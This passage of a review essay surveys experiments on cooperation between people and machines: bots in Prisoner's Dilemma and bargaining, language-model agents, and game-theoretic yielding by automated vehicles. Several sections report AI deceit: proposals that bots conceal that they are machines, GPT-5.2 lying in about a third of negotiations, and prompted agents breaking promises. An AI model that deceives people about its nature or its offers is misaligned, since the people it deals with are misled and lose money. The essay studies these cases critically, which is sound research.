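The messages seem essential. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a follow-up to this work, notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them, although it does much better with copies of itself.

Pairs of S# were the most successful of all, for two reasons. Once cooperation was established, S# usually kept to it, whereas many people tried defecting and almost always earned less for it. S# also generally did what it had proposed, while a sizeable share of people did not. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs if people had been as loyal and honest as S#. That estimate assumes the players would otherwise have behaved exactly as they did, which is doubtful because a person who trusts a partner more will probably change in other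 ways too.

These results are encouraging for cooperation between machines and people who have their own interests. But the researchers tested only a handful of two-player games in which both players could see everything, and they hid from participants which players were machines.

### What disclosure costs

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested how much hiding a machine's identity mattered. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or S++, the version that sends no messages. They told about half the participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

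Across all rounds, whatever participants had been told about their partner, they cooperated 46 per cent of the time with the bot and 41 per cent with a person. The bot's advantage grew over time because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with the bot held steady. But participants who thought they were facing a bot cooperated less throughout. For a bot that disclosed what it was, this reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which erased its advantage. Over most of the game, participants cooperated less with a disclosed bot than with a person they knew to be a person. The bot caught up near the end only because cooperation between people had declined.

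The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after the researchers controlled for the partner's earlier moves. People seem to have been slower to reward a cooperative move when they thought a machine had made it. The bot's aspiration level started at the payoff for mutual cooperation and fell as people defected. It fell further when the bot disclosed that it was a bot, and a lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A small early prejudice can therefore make both sides less cooperative.

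As a simple remedy, the researchers told another 190 people that their partner was a bot but that people do better if they treat it like a human. The advice had essentially no effect on their behavior.

A designer who wants both cooperation and honesty can't have the machine ask each person for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might instead agree to a general policy that lets machines conceal what they are in some settings. They compare this to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen, but acknowledge that blind auditions serve fairness as well as efficiency, while hiding a machine's identity may conflict with respect and dignity.

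The comparison with blind auditions is even weaker when interests conflict. Someone who holds blind auditions chooses the screen and benefits from it. When a machine is concealed, its owner has the most obvious reason to want it hidden, while the person dealing with it bears the risk if it defects. Participants who cooperated more did earn more, with bots as well as with people, but this is only a correlation, and having a cooperative partner would be expected to increase both cooperation and earnings.

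Concealment might not work for long, either. The experiment measured the effect of a lie that people believed. If everyone knew that a partner presented as human could be a bot, people might become warier of all partners, including human ones. Conversation may also be a better option than concealment. S++ had no way to talk, but the "fair" language-model agents mentioned earlier overcame the penalty through conversation.

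### Coins and the freedom to leave

S++ and S# calculate their compromises from the rules. An agent that starts with no strategies has to learn to cooperate on its own, and what it learns depends on how much weight its designers give the other player's reward.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied this with a video game called Coins. Two players of different colours move around a small room where coins of both colours appear. A player gets one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Each player therefore gains by picking up every coin, but their combined score is highest when each takes only their own colour.

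The researchers trained agents by self-play to maximise

*U* = *r*(own) × cos θ + *r*(other) × sin θ

The angle θ is the agent's *social value orientation*, which sets how much the other player's reward counts relative to its own. An agent at 0° counts only its own points, while one at 45° counts both players' points equally, so taking the other's coin is worth (1 − 2) × 0.71 = −0.71 to it.

The selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and their combined score stayed around zero throughout training. Taking a coin of one's own colour adds one point to the joint total and taking one of the other player's colour subtracts one, so two players who take both colours equally often have a combined score of zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and picked up fewer coins, but they learned to avoid the other player's colour and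 their scores rose.

For the experiments with people, the researchers also made one selfish and one prosocial agent unreliable by replacing half of their moves with random ones. The resulting four agents played with 501 people across three studies. In the first two, 101 and 99 people played twelve one-minute games, rated each agent's warmth and competence after every game, and said which agent in each pair they preferred. The second study added two points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. In the third, 301 people each played one game with one agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next game with the same agent or alone.

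| Study | Variation explained by the person's score | Variation explained by impressions | Effect of one extra point of warmth on the odds of preferring the agent | Effect of one extra point of competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stated preference | 36% | 44% | × 2.2 | × 0.78 |
| 2: no losses | 21% | 50% | × 2.6 | × 0.81 |
| 3: play on or alone | 10% | 24% | × 2.1 | not significant |

In each study, people's impressions predicted their preferences better than their own scores did. Warmth mattered most. People saw the prosocial agents as much warmer (2.5 against 0.8 in the first study, on a five-point scale) and preferred them. Surprisingly, competence counted against an agent in the first two studies. People liked the unreliable selfish agent better than the reliable one, perhaps because a competent rival is better at taking their coins. But competence still counted against an agent when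 the researchers took the score into account, so lost points can't be the whole reason.

The comparison with the score needs some caution because the screen never showed players their running totals, so they had to judge an agent mostly by how it behaved. A visible score might have mattered more. Players also rated the agents just before stating a preference, and may have made the two answers agree.

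The third study is the most convincing because people had to play the next game the way they chose, so their choice to stay or leave had consequences. It also let them leave their partner, which most experiments on machines and social dilemmas don't. Someone who can't leave a selfish partner has to tolerate the selfishness or retaliate, and in Chicken retaliation means a standoff in which neither player gets any points. Suppose Blue can leave, and both players would then get 40 points a round elsewhere. If Red always pushes, Blue would get only 20 by staying, so Blue leaves and Red drops from 100 to 40. If Red takes turns, Blue stays and both average 60. Even a selfish Red therefore has a reason to be fair, without Blue having to punish anyone.

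People's freedom to leave can therefore restrain a machine that needs partners, such as a negotiating program they can decline to use. It does little for a driver at the truck, who can't choose which oncoming vehicle to meet.

Several players also wrote that they felt bad about taking coins from prosocial agents, which complicates the picture of people exploiting machines without guilt in one-shot games. One wrote that an agent's niceness "made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". Another felt bad about stealing coins from an easy target but stole them anyway.

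### Whether a kind machine makes people kinder

The evidence so far favours machines that reward cooperation and respond to defection, but in one mathematical model, unconditional help worked better in some populations. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compared "Samaritan" AI agents, which help everyone, with "Discriminatory" agents, which help only cooperators. Samaritans produced more cooperation among simulated people in slow-moving societies, while Discriminatory agents did so only in fast-moving ones.

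Here "slow" and "fast" describe how strongly people respond to success. An earlier version of the model, by Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, gives the details. Each simulated person plays one-shot games and now and then compares results with another player. The chance of copying that player's strategy is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

If β is zero, copying is a coin toss and success doesn't matter. If β is large, people nearly always copy whoever earned more.

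Samaritan and Discriminatory agents promote cooperation in different ways. Samaritans always cooperate, and simulated people can copy them. With the payoffs used here, a defector earns 30 points more than a cooperator from an encounter with a Samaritan (100 against 70). When β is small, meaning that people respond weakly to payoffs, the Samaritans' example outweighs this incentive to defect. Nobody copies Discriminatory agents in this model, but a cooperator earns 40 points more than a defector from an encounter with one (70 against 30). This incentive helps most when people respond strongly to payoffs.

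This result depends on assumptions that may not hold for real people. The basic model assumes that people copy a kind machine much as they would a kind person, and that the Discriminatory agents always recognise a cooperator. Zimmaro and colleagues add that, when people can tell machines from humans, they cooperate more if they ignore how well the machines perform. A real person who watches a Samaritan lose points to defectors might just as easily conclude that machines are there to be exploited. Blonski and colleagues' participants exploited a program that always opened with cooperation often enough to earn 50% more than it did. An experiment could measure which lesson people draw by having a group play many rounds with each kind of machine and then checking how its members treat one another.

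## What conversation and promises do when interests conflict

Two cooks who share a score have no reason to lie to each other or withhold information, but someone haggling over a used car can lose money by revealing too much. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10,000 and the seller would accept anything above $8,000. Both gain from any price in between. But if the buyer reveals his limit and the seller hides hers, she can ask for $9,900, and he still does better by buying than by walking away. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) cites older bargaining theory that a party who knows both limits should capture most of the gain when the other knows only its own. When language models bargained with each other in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), buyers that conceded quickly revealed how much they would pay and kept less of the gain.

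### What cheap talk can convey

The buyer could also lie about his limit. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it is free to send, commits nobody to anything and cannot be checked. Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry information when interests conflict, but less as those interests diverge further.

Suppose a builder knows how long a job will take, and the client knows only that it will take between 0 and 100 days, with every length equally likely. The client wants to set a deadline equal to the true length, while the builder wants ten days more than he needs. Each is worse off the further the deadline is from the one they want. If the client believed exact figures, the builder would add ten days to the true one, so exact figures are not credible.

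He can credibly say whether the job is "short" or "long", though, if both understand "short" to mean under 30 days. The client then sets a deadline of 15 days for a short job and 65 for a long one. A builder who needs 20 days would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he truthfully says "short". One who needs 35 would like 45, which is closer to 65, so he truthfully says "long". If the builder wanted only five extra days, he could credibly use three categories instead of two. If he wanted 25 or more, nothing he said would be credible. (Even when talk can work, it may not. If the client ignores everything the builder says, he has no reason to say anything meaningful, and that is an equilibrium too.)

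Promises about one's next move raise a similar problem. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who intends to defect gains as much from saying "I'll cooperate" as an honest player does, so in theory the promise carries no information. But in the Stag Hunt from earlier, a hunter who plans to go after a hare gets 50 points whatever the partner does, so lying about the plan gains nothing. Since repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, talking may also help players cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

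### Chat in a repeated game

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether talking helps when one player is a machine. They had 234 people at two British universities each play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each round. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing.

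In three of the four conditions, people knew they were playing GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, which began each game with no memory of earlier ones. One group couldn't chat with it, one could chat for three minutes before the first round, and one for two minutes before every round. In the fourth condition, people played each other and chatted before every round. The table shows how often people cooperated and the estimated share who followed each of the four main strategies.

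| Partner and chat | People cooperated | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 6% | 9% | 40% | 40% |
| AI, before first round | 84% | 14% | 8% | 56% | 2% |
| AI, before every round | 85% | 40% | 0% | 12% | 6% |
| Person, before every round | 76% | 15% | 40% | 28% | 5% |

With these payoffs, the two thresholds for sustaining cooperation described earlier are 0.35 and 0.65, so cooperation was possible in every condition at 0.8. Without chat, people cooperated only half the time, although the AI opened almost every game by cooperating and then mostly played tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns an average of 105 points a game and always cooperating earns 150, so the people who always defected scored lower than they could have.

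A single chat nearly eliminated this strategy, probably because the AI explained what it was going to do. Before the first round, 98 per cent of its contributions stated a rule for the whole game, most often tit-for-tat, compared with 21 per cent of people's. People playing each other typically wrote two words and never mentioned punishment. The AI also rarely defected first, so there were few breakdowns in cooperation for later chats to repair.

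The chat sessions with the AI took place in Lancaster and the other two conditions in Birmingham, so participants were not randomly assigned to the chat condition. A difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps.

When people could chat before every round, they showed no sign of a machine penalty. They cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a person, or 3 points more in the last three games, but neither difference was significant. The experiment can't show that chat removed a penalty, because no one played another person without chat.

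The strategy estimates are less certain. Among people who chatted before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the AI. These strategies look identical until someone defects, and only 16 per cent of rounds with the AI in that condition came after a defection. Tit-for-tat was clearly less common against the AI than against a person, but the increase in unconditional cooperation fell just short of statistical significance. People who chatted only once with the AI mostly played grim trigger, a strict strategy that answers a defection by defecting in every later round.

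#### Who kept their word

Anwar and Georgalos also report that players kept 94 to 98 per cent of their promises to cooperate if the other player did, but carried out only 50 per cent of their threats to punish. These figures combine people and GPT-5.2, and the AI made nearly all of the promises and threats. With chat before every round, 64 per cent of its contributions contained a threat, compared with under 2 per cent of people's. The contrast between promises and threats therefore mostly reflects GPT-5.2's behaviour, although Anwar and Georgalos present it as a finding about the participants.

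People did make simpler promises, such as saying that they would cooperate in the coming round. Before the first round, they made about 190 of these to the AI, and it made about 475 to them. Only about 32 of all these promises were followed by a defection. People therefore kept at least 83 per cent of their promises to the AI, even if all 32 were theirs. Between two people, cooperation followed 85 per cent of such promises and 78 per cent of messages without a promise.

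Anwar and Georgalos describe the threats as largely bluff, but some may not have been. They counted threats made in the chat right after a defection and checked whether the player who made the threat defected in the next choice. By this measure, a player who says "do that again and I'll stop cooperating" and then cooperates once more is bluffing, even though that player is giving a second chance. Without chat, the AI punished defections almost every time.

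### Promises to strangers

If two players will never meet again, neither can punish a broken promise in a later round. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* studied this situation with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner and after each side had sent two messages. Mutual cooperation earned both players 70 points and mutual defection 40. If only one player defected, the defector got 80 and the other player 10.

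Each machine was a copy of GPT-4 prompted to take on one of three personas. Cooperative agents were to care about both players' payoffs, and selfish agents only about their own. Fair agents were to value fairness but put their own interests somewhat ahead of the other player's. The table shows results for the half of the students who knew whether they were playing people or machines.

| Partner | Agreed to cooperate | Student then defected | Partner then defected | Student cooperation compared with human pairs |
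|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | −3.8 points |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | −16.9 points |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | −26.5 points |

Only the fair agents got about as much cooperation as people did. Students made and kept an agreement in about 38 per cent of rounds with fair agents and 41 per cent with each other. Both rates were low, and the difference between them wasn't significant.

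Students defected after two-thirds of their agreements with the cooperative agents, which never broke an agreement themselves. Distrust can't explain this, because students rated these agents the most trustworthy, at 2.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for fair agents and −0.6 for people. Each time a student defected against a cooperating agent, the student gained 10 points and the agent lost 60. This pattern looks much like the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found in the United States.

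#### Whether broken promises help

The researchers fitted a curve to the data from all three kinds of agent, and found that students cooperated more as the agents broke more promises, up to a point, and then cooperated less. They suggest that fair agents did well because they resembled people, who are willing to cooperate but stop when others don't. The curve may therefore not mean that machines should break a promise now and then.

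However, the curve mostly reflects the difference between the three personas. The cooperative agents are at zero, the fair agents at around a tenth and the selfish agents at around seven-tenths. The personas also affected what the agents wrote. Fair agents reached more agreements than the others, and students who played with them expected more cooperation from their fellow students. The messages could have caused either difference.

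It is also unclear why a broken promise would make a selfish student more cooperative. Students never met the same partner twice, so they couldn't avoid later punishment by behaving better. They could learn from a broken promise only that such machines sometimes defect. That gave them more reason to defect, because defecting earns a player 10 points more than cooperating against a cooperator and 30 points more against a defector.

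The other half of the students knew only that their partners might be people or machines. Fair agents broke 12.6 per cent of their agreements with these students and cooperative agents broke 0.2 per cent, yet the students cooperated only 4 points more with the fair agents, not a significant difference. If broken promises increased cooperation, they should have done so in this group too.

Every comparison between fair and cooperative agents is also a comparison between cities. Among students who knew what they were playing against, those with fair agents were in Xi'an and all the others were in Kunming. One of the two fair-agent groups had an average age of 25 and was 78 per cent women, while the Kunming groups averaged 20 to 22 and were 46 to 64 per cent women. The comparison between cooperative agents and people is more reliable because both groups were in Kunming. So is the comparison between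 fair agents and people among the students who didn't know, since both of those groups were in Xi'an. A better test would give one agent a fixed set of messages and vary only how often it defects.

### Why reliability worked in one experiment and failed in the other

GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, and people cooperated with it 84 or 85 per cent of the time when they could chat. The cooperative GPT-4 agents were even more reliable, but students took advantage of them. The most important difference is probably what happened after a defection. A person who began defecting against GPT-5.2 gained 7 points immediately but, if it defected in return, lost 13 in each of the four further rounds they could expect, or 52 in all. A student who defected against a cooperative agent gained 10 points and never played with that agent again.

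The size of the immediate temptation doesn't explain the results. Relative to the payoff for mutual cooperation, it was larger in Britain (7 on top of 30) than in China (10 on top of 70). People as well as machines fare worse with strangers. Chinese students broke 45 per cent of their agreements with each other, while people in Britain cooperated after 85 per cent of their promises to each other.

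Neither repeated play nor chat was enough by itself. Without chat, people playing repeatedly with GPT-5.2 cooperated only half the time, and students broke the agreements they had reached in chat with the cooperative agents. Talking seems to have worked in Britain because the AI could tell people how it would respond, and they would still be playing when it did. That fits S#, whose messages told people what it would do if they defected. But the two experiments also differ in country, model and length of chat, and nobody has varied both chat and the chance of meeting again in a single experiment with the same machine.

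### Bargaining over the gain

In these games, the experimenter decides how much each player gets from cooperating. In bargaining, the players have to divide the gain themselves and can lose all of it if they don't agree.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in Osaka bargained over how to divide 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4, without chat. The first player proposed a division. If the second player rejected it, they made a counter-offer, and if the first player rejected that, the first player made a final offer. Each delay reduced the first player's points to 60 per cent of their value and the second player's to 40 per cent.

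Two purely selfish players can work out the result by starting from the end. In the final offer, the first player could claim all 100 points, which by then would be worth 36 to the first player. To match this, the second player would have to make a counter-offer of 60 points (60 × 0.6 = 36), keeping 40 that would be worth 16 to the second player. The first player can therefore open by offering 16, and the second has no reason to refuse.

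Real people were far more generous, offering 41.7 points on average to another person and 38.2 to the AI. They proposed an equal split 27 times out of 130 to a person and 9 out of 130 to the AI. But they accepted offers below 50 about as often from the AI (86 per cent) as from a person (85 per cent).

In a third condition, the AI's earnings could go to another participant. People offered it no more on average, but accepted 98 per cent of its low offers. Fu and colleagues suggest that people didn't want to hurt whoever might receive the money. But people may also have been acting selfishly. Participants were told only that their *own* payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, not that an AI's points could go to somebody else. If they thought this meant the AI they were playing with, they had a selfish reason to let it earn more. The condition also had only 26 participants.

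*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested the effect of the label alone in a much larger experiment. In groups of three, 2,234 Americans bargained over 12 points, and any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but some were shown to the others as AI, and nobody knew their own label. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less. The others left them out of agreements slightly more often, but about 71 per cent of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements that did include them. When players labelled human could make an offer to an opponent of either label, they offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

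Telling players that the AI represented a person made almost no difference. The gap was 15 pence a round, compared with 16 pence when the AI was described as independent. Godazgar and colleagues can't rule out a modest effect, but their result is much less encouraging than that of von Schenk and colleagues, who found that people became considerably more generous when a person received the machine's earnings. One possible reason is that players who make low offers in bargaining may do so because they expect an AI to accept less, rather than because they lack concern.

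Neither bargaining experiment allowed conversation. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Huang (2026) that suggests conversation can matter. Human retailers negotiated with language-model suppliers. In most conditions, the retailers did about as well as people do with each other. But the models got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only offers.

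Conversation doesn't always protect people, though. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had American business students negotiate by chat with an agent built on GPT-5, and neither side knew the other's limit. When students were selling a property and price was the only issue, they got 39.7 per cent of the gain. When they negotiated a job contract with several terms, they got 53.8 per cent, which was not significantly different from the agent's share.

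A deal with several terms gives both sides a reason to be partly open. If a candidate cares most about the start date and the employer about the salary, each can give way on the other's priority, but only if they know what it is. Both gain by saying which terms matter most to them, but still not by saying how little they would accept. The students had also just been taught this kind of negotiation, which may explain their better result.

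Zhu and colleagues also estimated from transcripts how often models lied, and put GPT-5.2's rate at about 34 per cent. The same model almost always kept its promises to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference fits the incentives. In the repeated game, GPT-5.2 earned more if its partner could rely on what it said. In a single price negotiation, a seller who falsely claims to have a better offer elsewhere may get a higher price, and the buyer may never find out.

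## How automated cars decide when to give way

When a driver and an automated vehicle meet at a broken-down truck, they cannot make promises to each other, so each has to predict what the other will do from the way it moves.

A simple planner predicts where everyone else will be and then chooses a path that keeps clear of them. Suppose the vehicle needs five seconds to get through a gap, and the next oncoming car could arrive in anywhere from three to nine seconds. No immediate move is certain to be safe, so the vehicle waits. In steady traffic there is always another car, so it may wait a very long time. Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010, in work on robots moving through crowds. The planner treats the other driver's path as fixed, although most drivers would slow down if they saw the vehicle already in the gap.

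Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, use the same name for a problem that better prediction would not solve. Most automated vehicles, they write, treat pedestrians as obstacles and always stop for them or drive around them. Once people learn this, they have no reason to wait, and on a busy street the vehicle may make no progress even if it correctly predicts that people will walk out in front of it. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, had already studied whether people could dominate the road in this way, using simulations without human participants.

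### Sequential Chicken

In 2018, Fox, Camara and colleagues proposed a model in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the point where their paths cross at a right angle. The model divides their paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They can't steer, signal or stop completely.

If the vehicle is *y* squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian *x* squares, their choices lead to one of four new positions:

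| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle slow | *V*(*y*−1, *x*−1) | *V*(*y*−1, *x*−2) |
| Vehicle fast | *V*(*y*−2, *x*−1) | *V*(*y*−2, *x*−2) |

*V* is the payoff each side can expect from that position onwards if both play well. Both sides lose some time with every turn, and reaching the crossing point together is much worse for them. Since the values at the crossing point are known, a computer can work backwards from there to find the best strategy at every distance.

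When two road users' paths cross, the one clearly nearer the crossing point goes first. If they are about equally near, they compete for priority until one slows down and the other doesn't, and the faster one then goes first.

A simplified version shows how the chance of yielding changes along the way. Suppose slowing down costs one second. If both slow down or neither does, they are still level and one decision closer. If they are still level after the last decision, they collide, which each counts as losing 100 seconds. Let *w* be the average cost to each of still being level after the present decision, and *p* the chance that the other slows down. Slowing down then costs 1 + *pw*, and keeping up speed costs (1 − *p*)*w*. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, these costs are equal, which gives

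*p* = (1 − 1/*w*) / 2

The cost of facing the decision at all is (*w* + 1)/2, and this becomes *w* for the decision before it.

| Decisions left | Cost of still being level afterwards | Chance that each slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 seconds | 8% |
| 8 | 1.8 seconds | 22% |
| 6 | 4.1 seconds | 38% |
| 4 | 13.4 seconds | 46% |
| 2 | 50.5 seconds | 49% |
| 1 | 100 seconds | 49.5% |

Far from the crossing point, both parties mostly keep going because they will have more chances to decide who gives way. Each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but the probability never exceeds one half, because if both nearly always slowed down, neither would get ahead. With ten decisions per encounter, they collide about once in 240 encounters. A larger penalty for colliding or more decisions would make collisions rarer, but never impossible.

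As in ordinary Chicken, the game also has equilibria in which one side always gives way and nobody gets hurt. If that side is the vehicle, it gets stuck waiting.

### Why accepting no risk leaves no bargaining power

Suppose a pedestrian would lose three seconds by waiting for the vehicle, and considers being hit as bad as losing three million seconds, or about five weeks. If she thinks the chance that the vehicle won't brake is *q*, her expected loss from stepping out is 3,000,000 × *q* seconds. She therefore waits if *q* is more than one in a million.

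If *q*, the probability of a collision, is zero, the pedestrian steps out. However much she fears a collision, the expected harm is still zero. The vehicle then loses time giving way to her and to every pedestrian after her. Even a tiny risk makes people wait, so the vehicle rarely has to act on it.

However, the risk deters people only if they believe in it, and they could hardly learn it from experience. Someone who stepped out a thousand times in front of a vehicle with a one-in-a-million chance of not braking would almost certainly see it brake every time. People instead rely on their own guesses about the vehicle's sensors and brakes, which may have little to do with the probability in its program. Even a real vehicle that always tries to stop can fail to see someone or need more room than it has, so people have some reason to wait for it, at least when it is close and moving fast. The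 model leaves this out, so it probably overstates how completely such a vehicle would freeze.

### Tests with people on foot

The model's crash cost has to be estimated from observations of people, and Camara, Fox and their collaborators have tried to measure it in several settings. No human drivers took part in the three tests below.

| Test | People | Other party | Other party's top speed | Crash cost that best fits the data |
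|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor grid | 18, in nine pairs | Another person | Two squares a turn | Two-thirds of a turn |
| Virtual reality | 11, 9 and 6 | Simulated vehicle | 30 km/h | Too high to measure against time |
| Real vehicle | 27 | Small one-person vehicle | 0.7 km/h | 3 seconds |

For *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction* (2018), Camara, Cosar and colleagues had pairs of university staff and students walk along crossing paths on a grid of 40-centimetre squares. About every two seconds, both held up a card showing how many squares they would move. The best-fitting model treated 11 per cent of their moves as random and implied that they considered a collision no worse than losing a little over a second. Bumping into each other at that pace wouldn't have hurt, and participants seem to have treated the exercise as a game to win.

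*Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) used virtual reality to simulate collisions without physical danger. Participants wearing headsets were asked to cross a road as they normally would, and did not know that the simulated vehicle was automated. The vehicle followed Sequential Chicken, slowing to 15 km/h if it yielded. Participants crossed in front of it 6 times out of 55 in the first experiment and 12 out of 130 in the second. In the third, where a smaller vehicle slowed to 4 km/h, they crossed 30 times out of 88.

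The fitted values were 330 for avoiding a crash and zero for saving time. Camara and colleagues describe this as valuing the avoidance of a crash 330 times as much as a small saving of time, but a ratio to zero has no meaning, and they acknowledge that the data can't distinguish 330 from infinity. If time counted for nothing, these people weren't playing Chicken, because someone with nothing to gain by going first will let the vehicle pass without being threatened.

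*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of the model with a real vehicle. Each of 27 people made 20 crossings in front of it. For safety, the researchers capped the vehicle's speed at 0.2 metres a second, far below walking pace, and slowed the pedestrians by making them step on every floor tile. A passenger held down a switch that cut the motors when released. If the passenger had to intervene, the pedestrian counted as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

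The passenger made three emergency stops. Each time, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the protection of the emergency stop. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57 per cent of the moments when pedestrian and vehicle were on course to meet. This figure is weak evidence of who was bolder, because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the encounters close.

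Pedestrians became more likely to slow down as they approached, much as the model predicts, but in the last metre nearly all of them yielded, rather than the predicted half. The model fit best when it treated a crash as being as bad as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have wanted to avoid passing uncomfortably close as well as colliding, or that they trusted the passenger to stop in time.

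In this kind of equilibrium, each side yields just often enough to make the other indifferent between slowing down and going on. Pedestrians' yielding rates therefore measure their own crash cost only if both sides have the same crash cost, as the model assumes. The vehicle's program used a crash cost of 100 seconds. The three tests support the general shape of the model, but the fitted costs differ too widely for a designer to use one on a street.

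### The objection to threatening people

The model's developers don't want vehicles to hit people. Camara and Fox call it unethical to program a vehicle to occasionally cause a crash on purpose, and they point out that a court might see a resulting death as premeditated. Engineers are responsible for making machines safe for the public, and there is almost no precedent for designing one to harm people deliberately, even if the harm is rare and many others benefit.

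They propose replacing the rare collision with a frequent small penalty. For the pedestrian above, a one-in-a-million chance of a collision is as bad as an even chance of a discomfort she would give up six seconds to avoid. Suggested penalties include sounding the horn or spraying water at people who block the way. Camara and Fox prefer that the vehicle intrude on the pedestrian's personal space. They draw on work by the anthropologist Edward Hall, who put the outer limit of personal space at 1.2 metres and that of the wider social zone at 3.6 metres.

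How close a vehicle can safely come depends on its stopping distance:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*μg*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time, *μ* the tyres' grip on the road and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a grip of 0.7, a vehicle can stop within 1.2 metres only if it is going slower than about 10 km/h. At 30 km/h, a vehicle that close to someone in its path could not avoid hitting them. The proposal therefore suits delivery robots and vehicles in shared pedestrian areas better than ordinary traffic.

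Even where it is safe, this makes members of the public uncomfortable without their consent. Camara and Fox compare it to a Facebook experiment that made some users sad, for which the company was criticised in 2014. The vehicle would treat a child, or someone who hadn't seen it, the same as a person taking advantage of it. The penalty may also lose its effect. If people dislike a close approach because they fear being hit, they may stop minding once they learn that the vehicle always stops.

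### Planning on the other driver's response

Vehicles can also influence people without threatening them. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues had a vehicle choose its plan *a* to maximise

*R*(*a*, *h*(*a*))

where *h*(*a*) is the driver's predicted response to that plan and *R* is the vehicle's reward. A planner that only predicts and avoids would use the same *h* whatever the vehicle did. To predict the response, they assumed that the driver also plans well, and they inferred the driver's goals from examples of driving, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning.

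The resulting vehicle would merge in front of a driver to make them slow down, or back up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Tests with people driving in the simulator confirmed that the vehicle could influence them.

In Chicken, planning this way amounts to moving first, which is worth 80 points more than moving second in the table used earlier. But it assumes that the driver will take the vehicle's move as given and respond to it. If the driver expects the vehicle to respond instead, both will push ahead, each expecting the other to give way. In a 2018 extension, the vehicle chose some of its actions to learn what kind of driver it was facing, which should make this mistake less common.

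Schwarting and colleagues took up the question of what kind of driver it is in 2019. They used social value orientation, the same measure that McKee and colleagues later gave their agents in Coins:

utility = cos(θ) × own reward + sin(θ) × other's reward

Drivers can also have a negative angle, meaning they want the other side to do badly. In the earlier Chicken example, a player whose partner yields became willing to yield too once she valued the partner's points at 0.6 times her own, which corresponds to an angle of about 31°. So if a vehicle is visibly braking and the oncoming driver brakes too, the vehicle can infer that the driver's angle is probably above 31°.

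The vehicle estimates each driver's angle from their recent movements, works out an equilibrium for drivers with those angles, and plans accordingly. Schwarting and colleagues tested this method on simulated merges and left turns and on recordings of motorway traffic, where it reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25 per cent. The drivers in the recordings were not reacting to the automated vehicle.

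This matters because a driver who could react would have a reason to seem selfish. If the vehicle estimates that a driver has a low angle, meaning a selfish one, it predicts that the driver will push ahead, so it gives way. The better it recognises selfish drivers, the sooner it rewards them by giving way, as in the earlier example of the fast learner and the pushy commuter.

Later work has mostly built on these two ideas rather than settling that problem. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, lists several further systems based on social value orientation, along with a vehicle that chooses which other cars to follow and copies them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Driving Decision Making Strategies Based on Social Value Orientation*, combine the measure with human involvement in decisions. They argue that vehicles built to maximise their own efficiency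 still clash with what human drivers expect.

### An intersection with 50 human drivers

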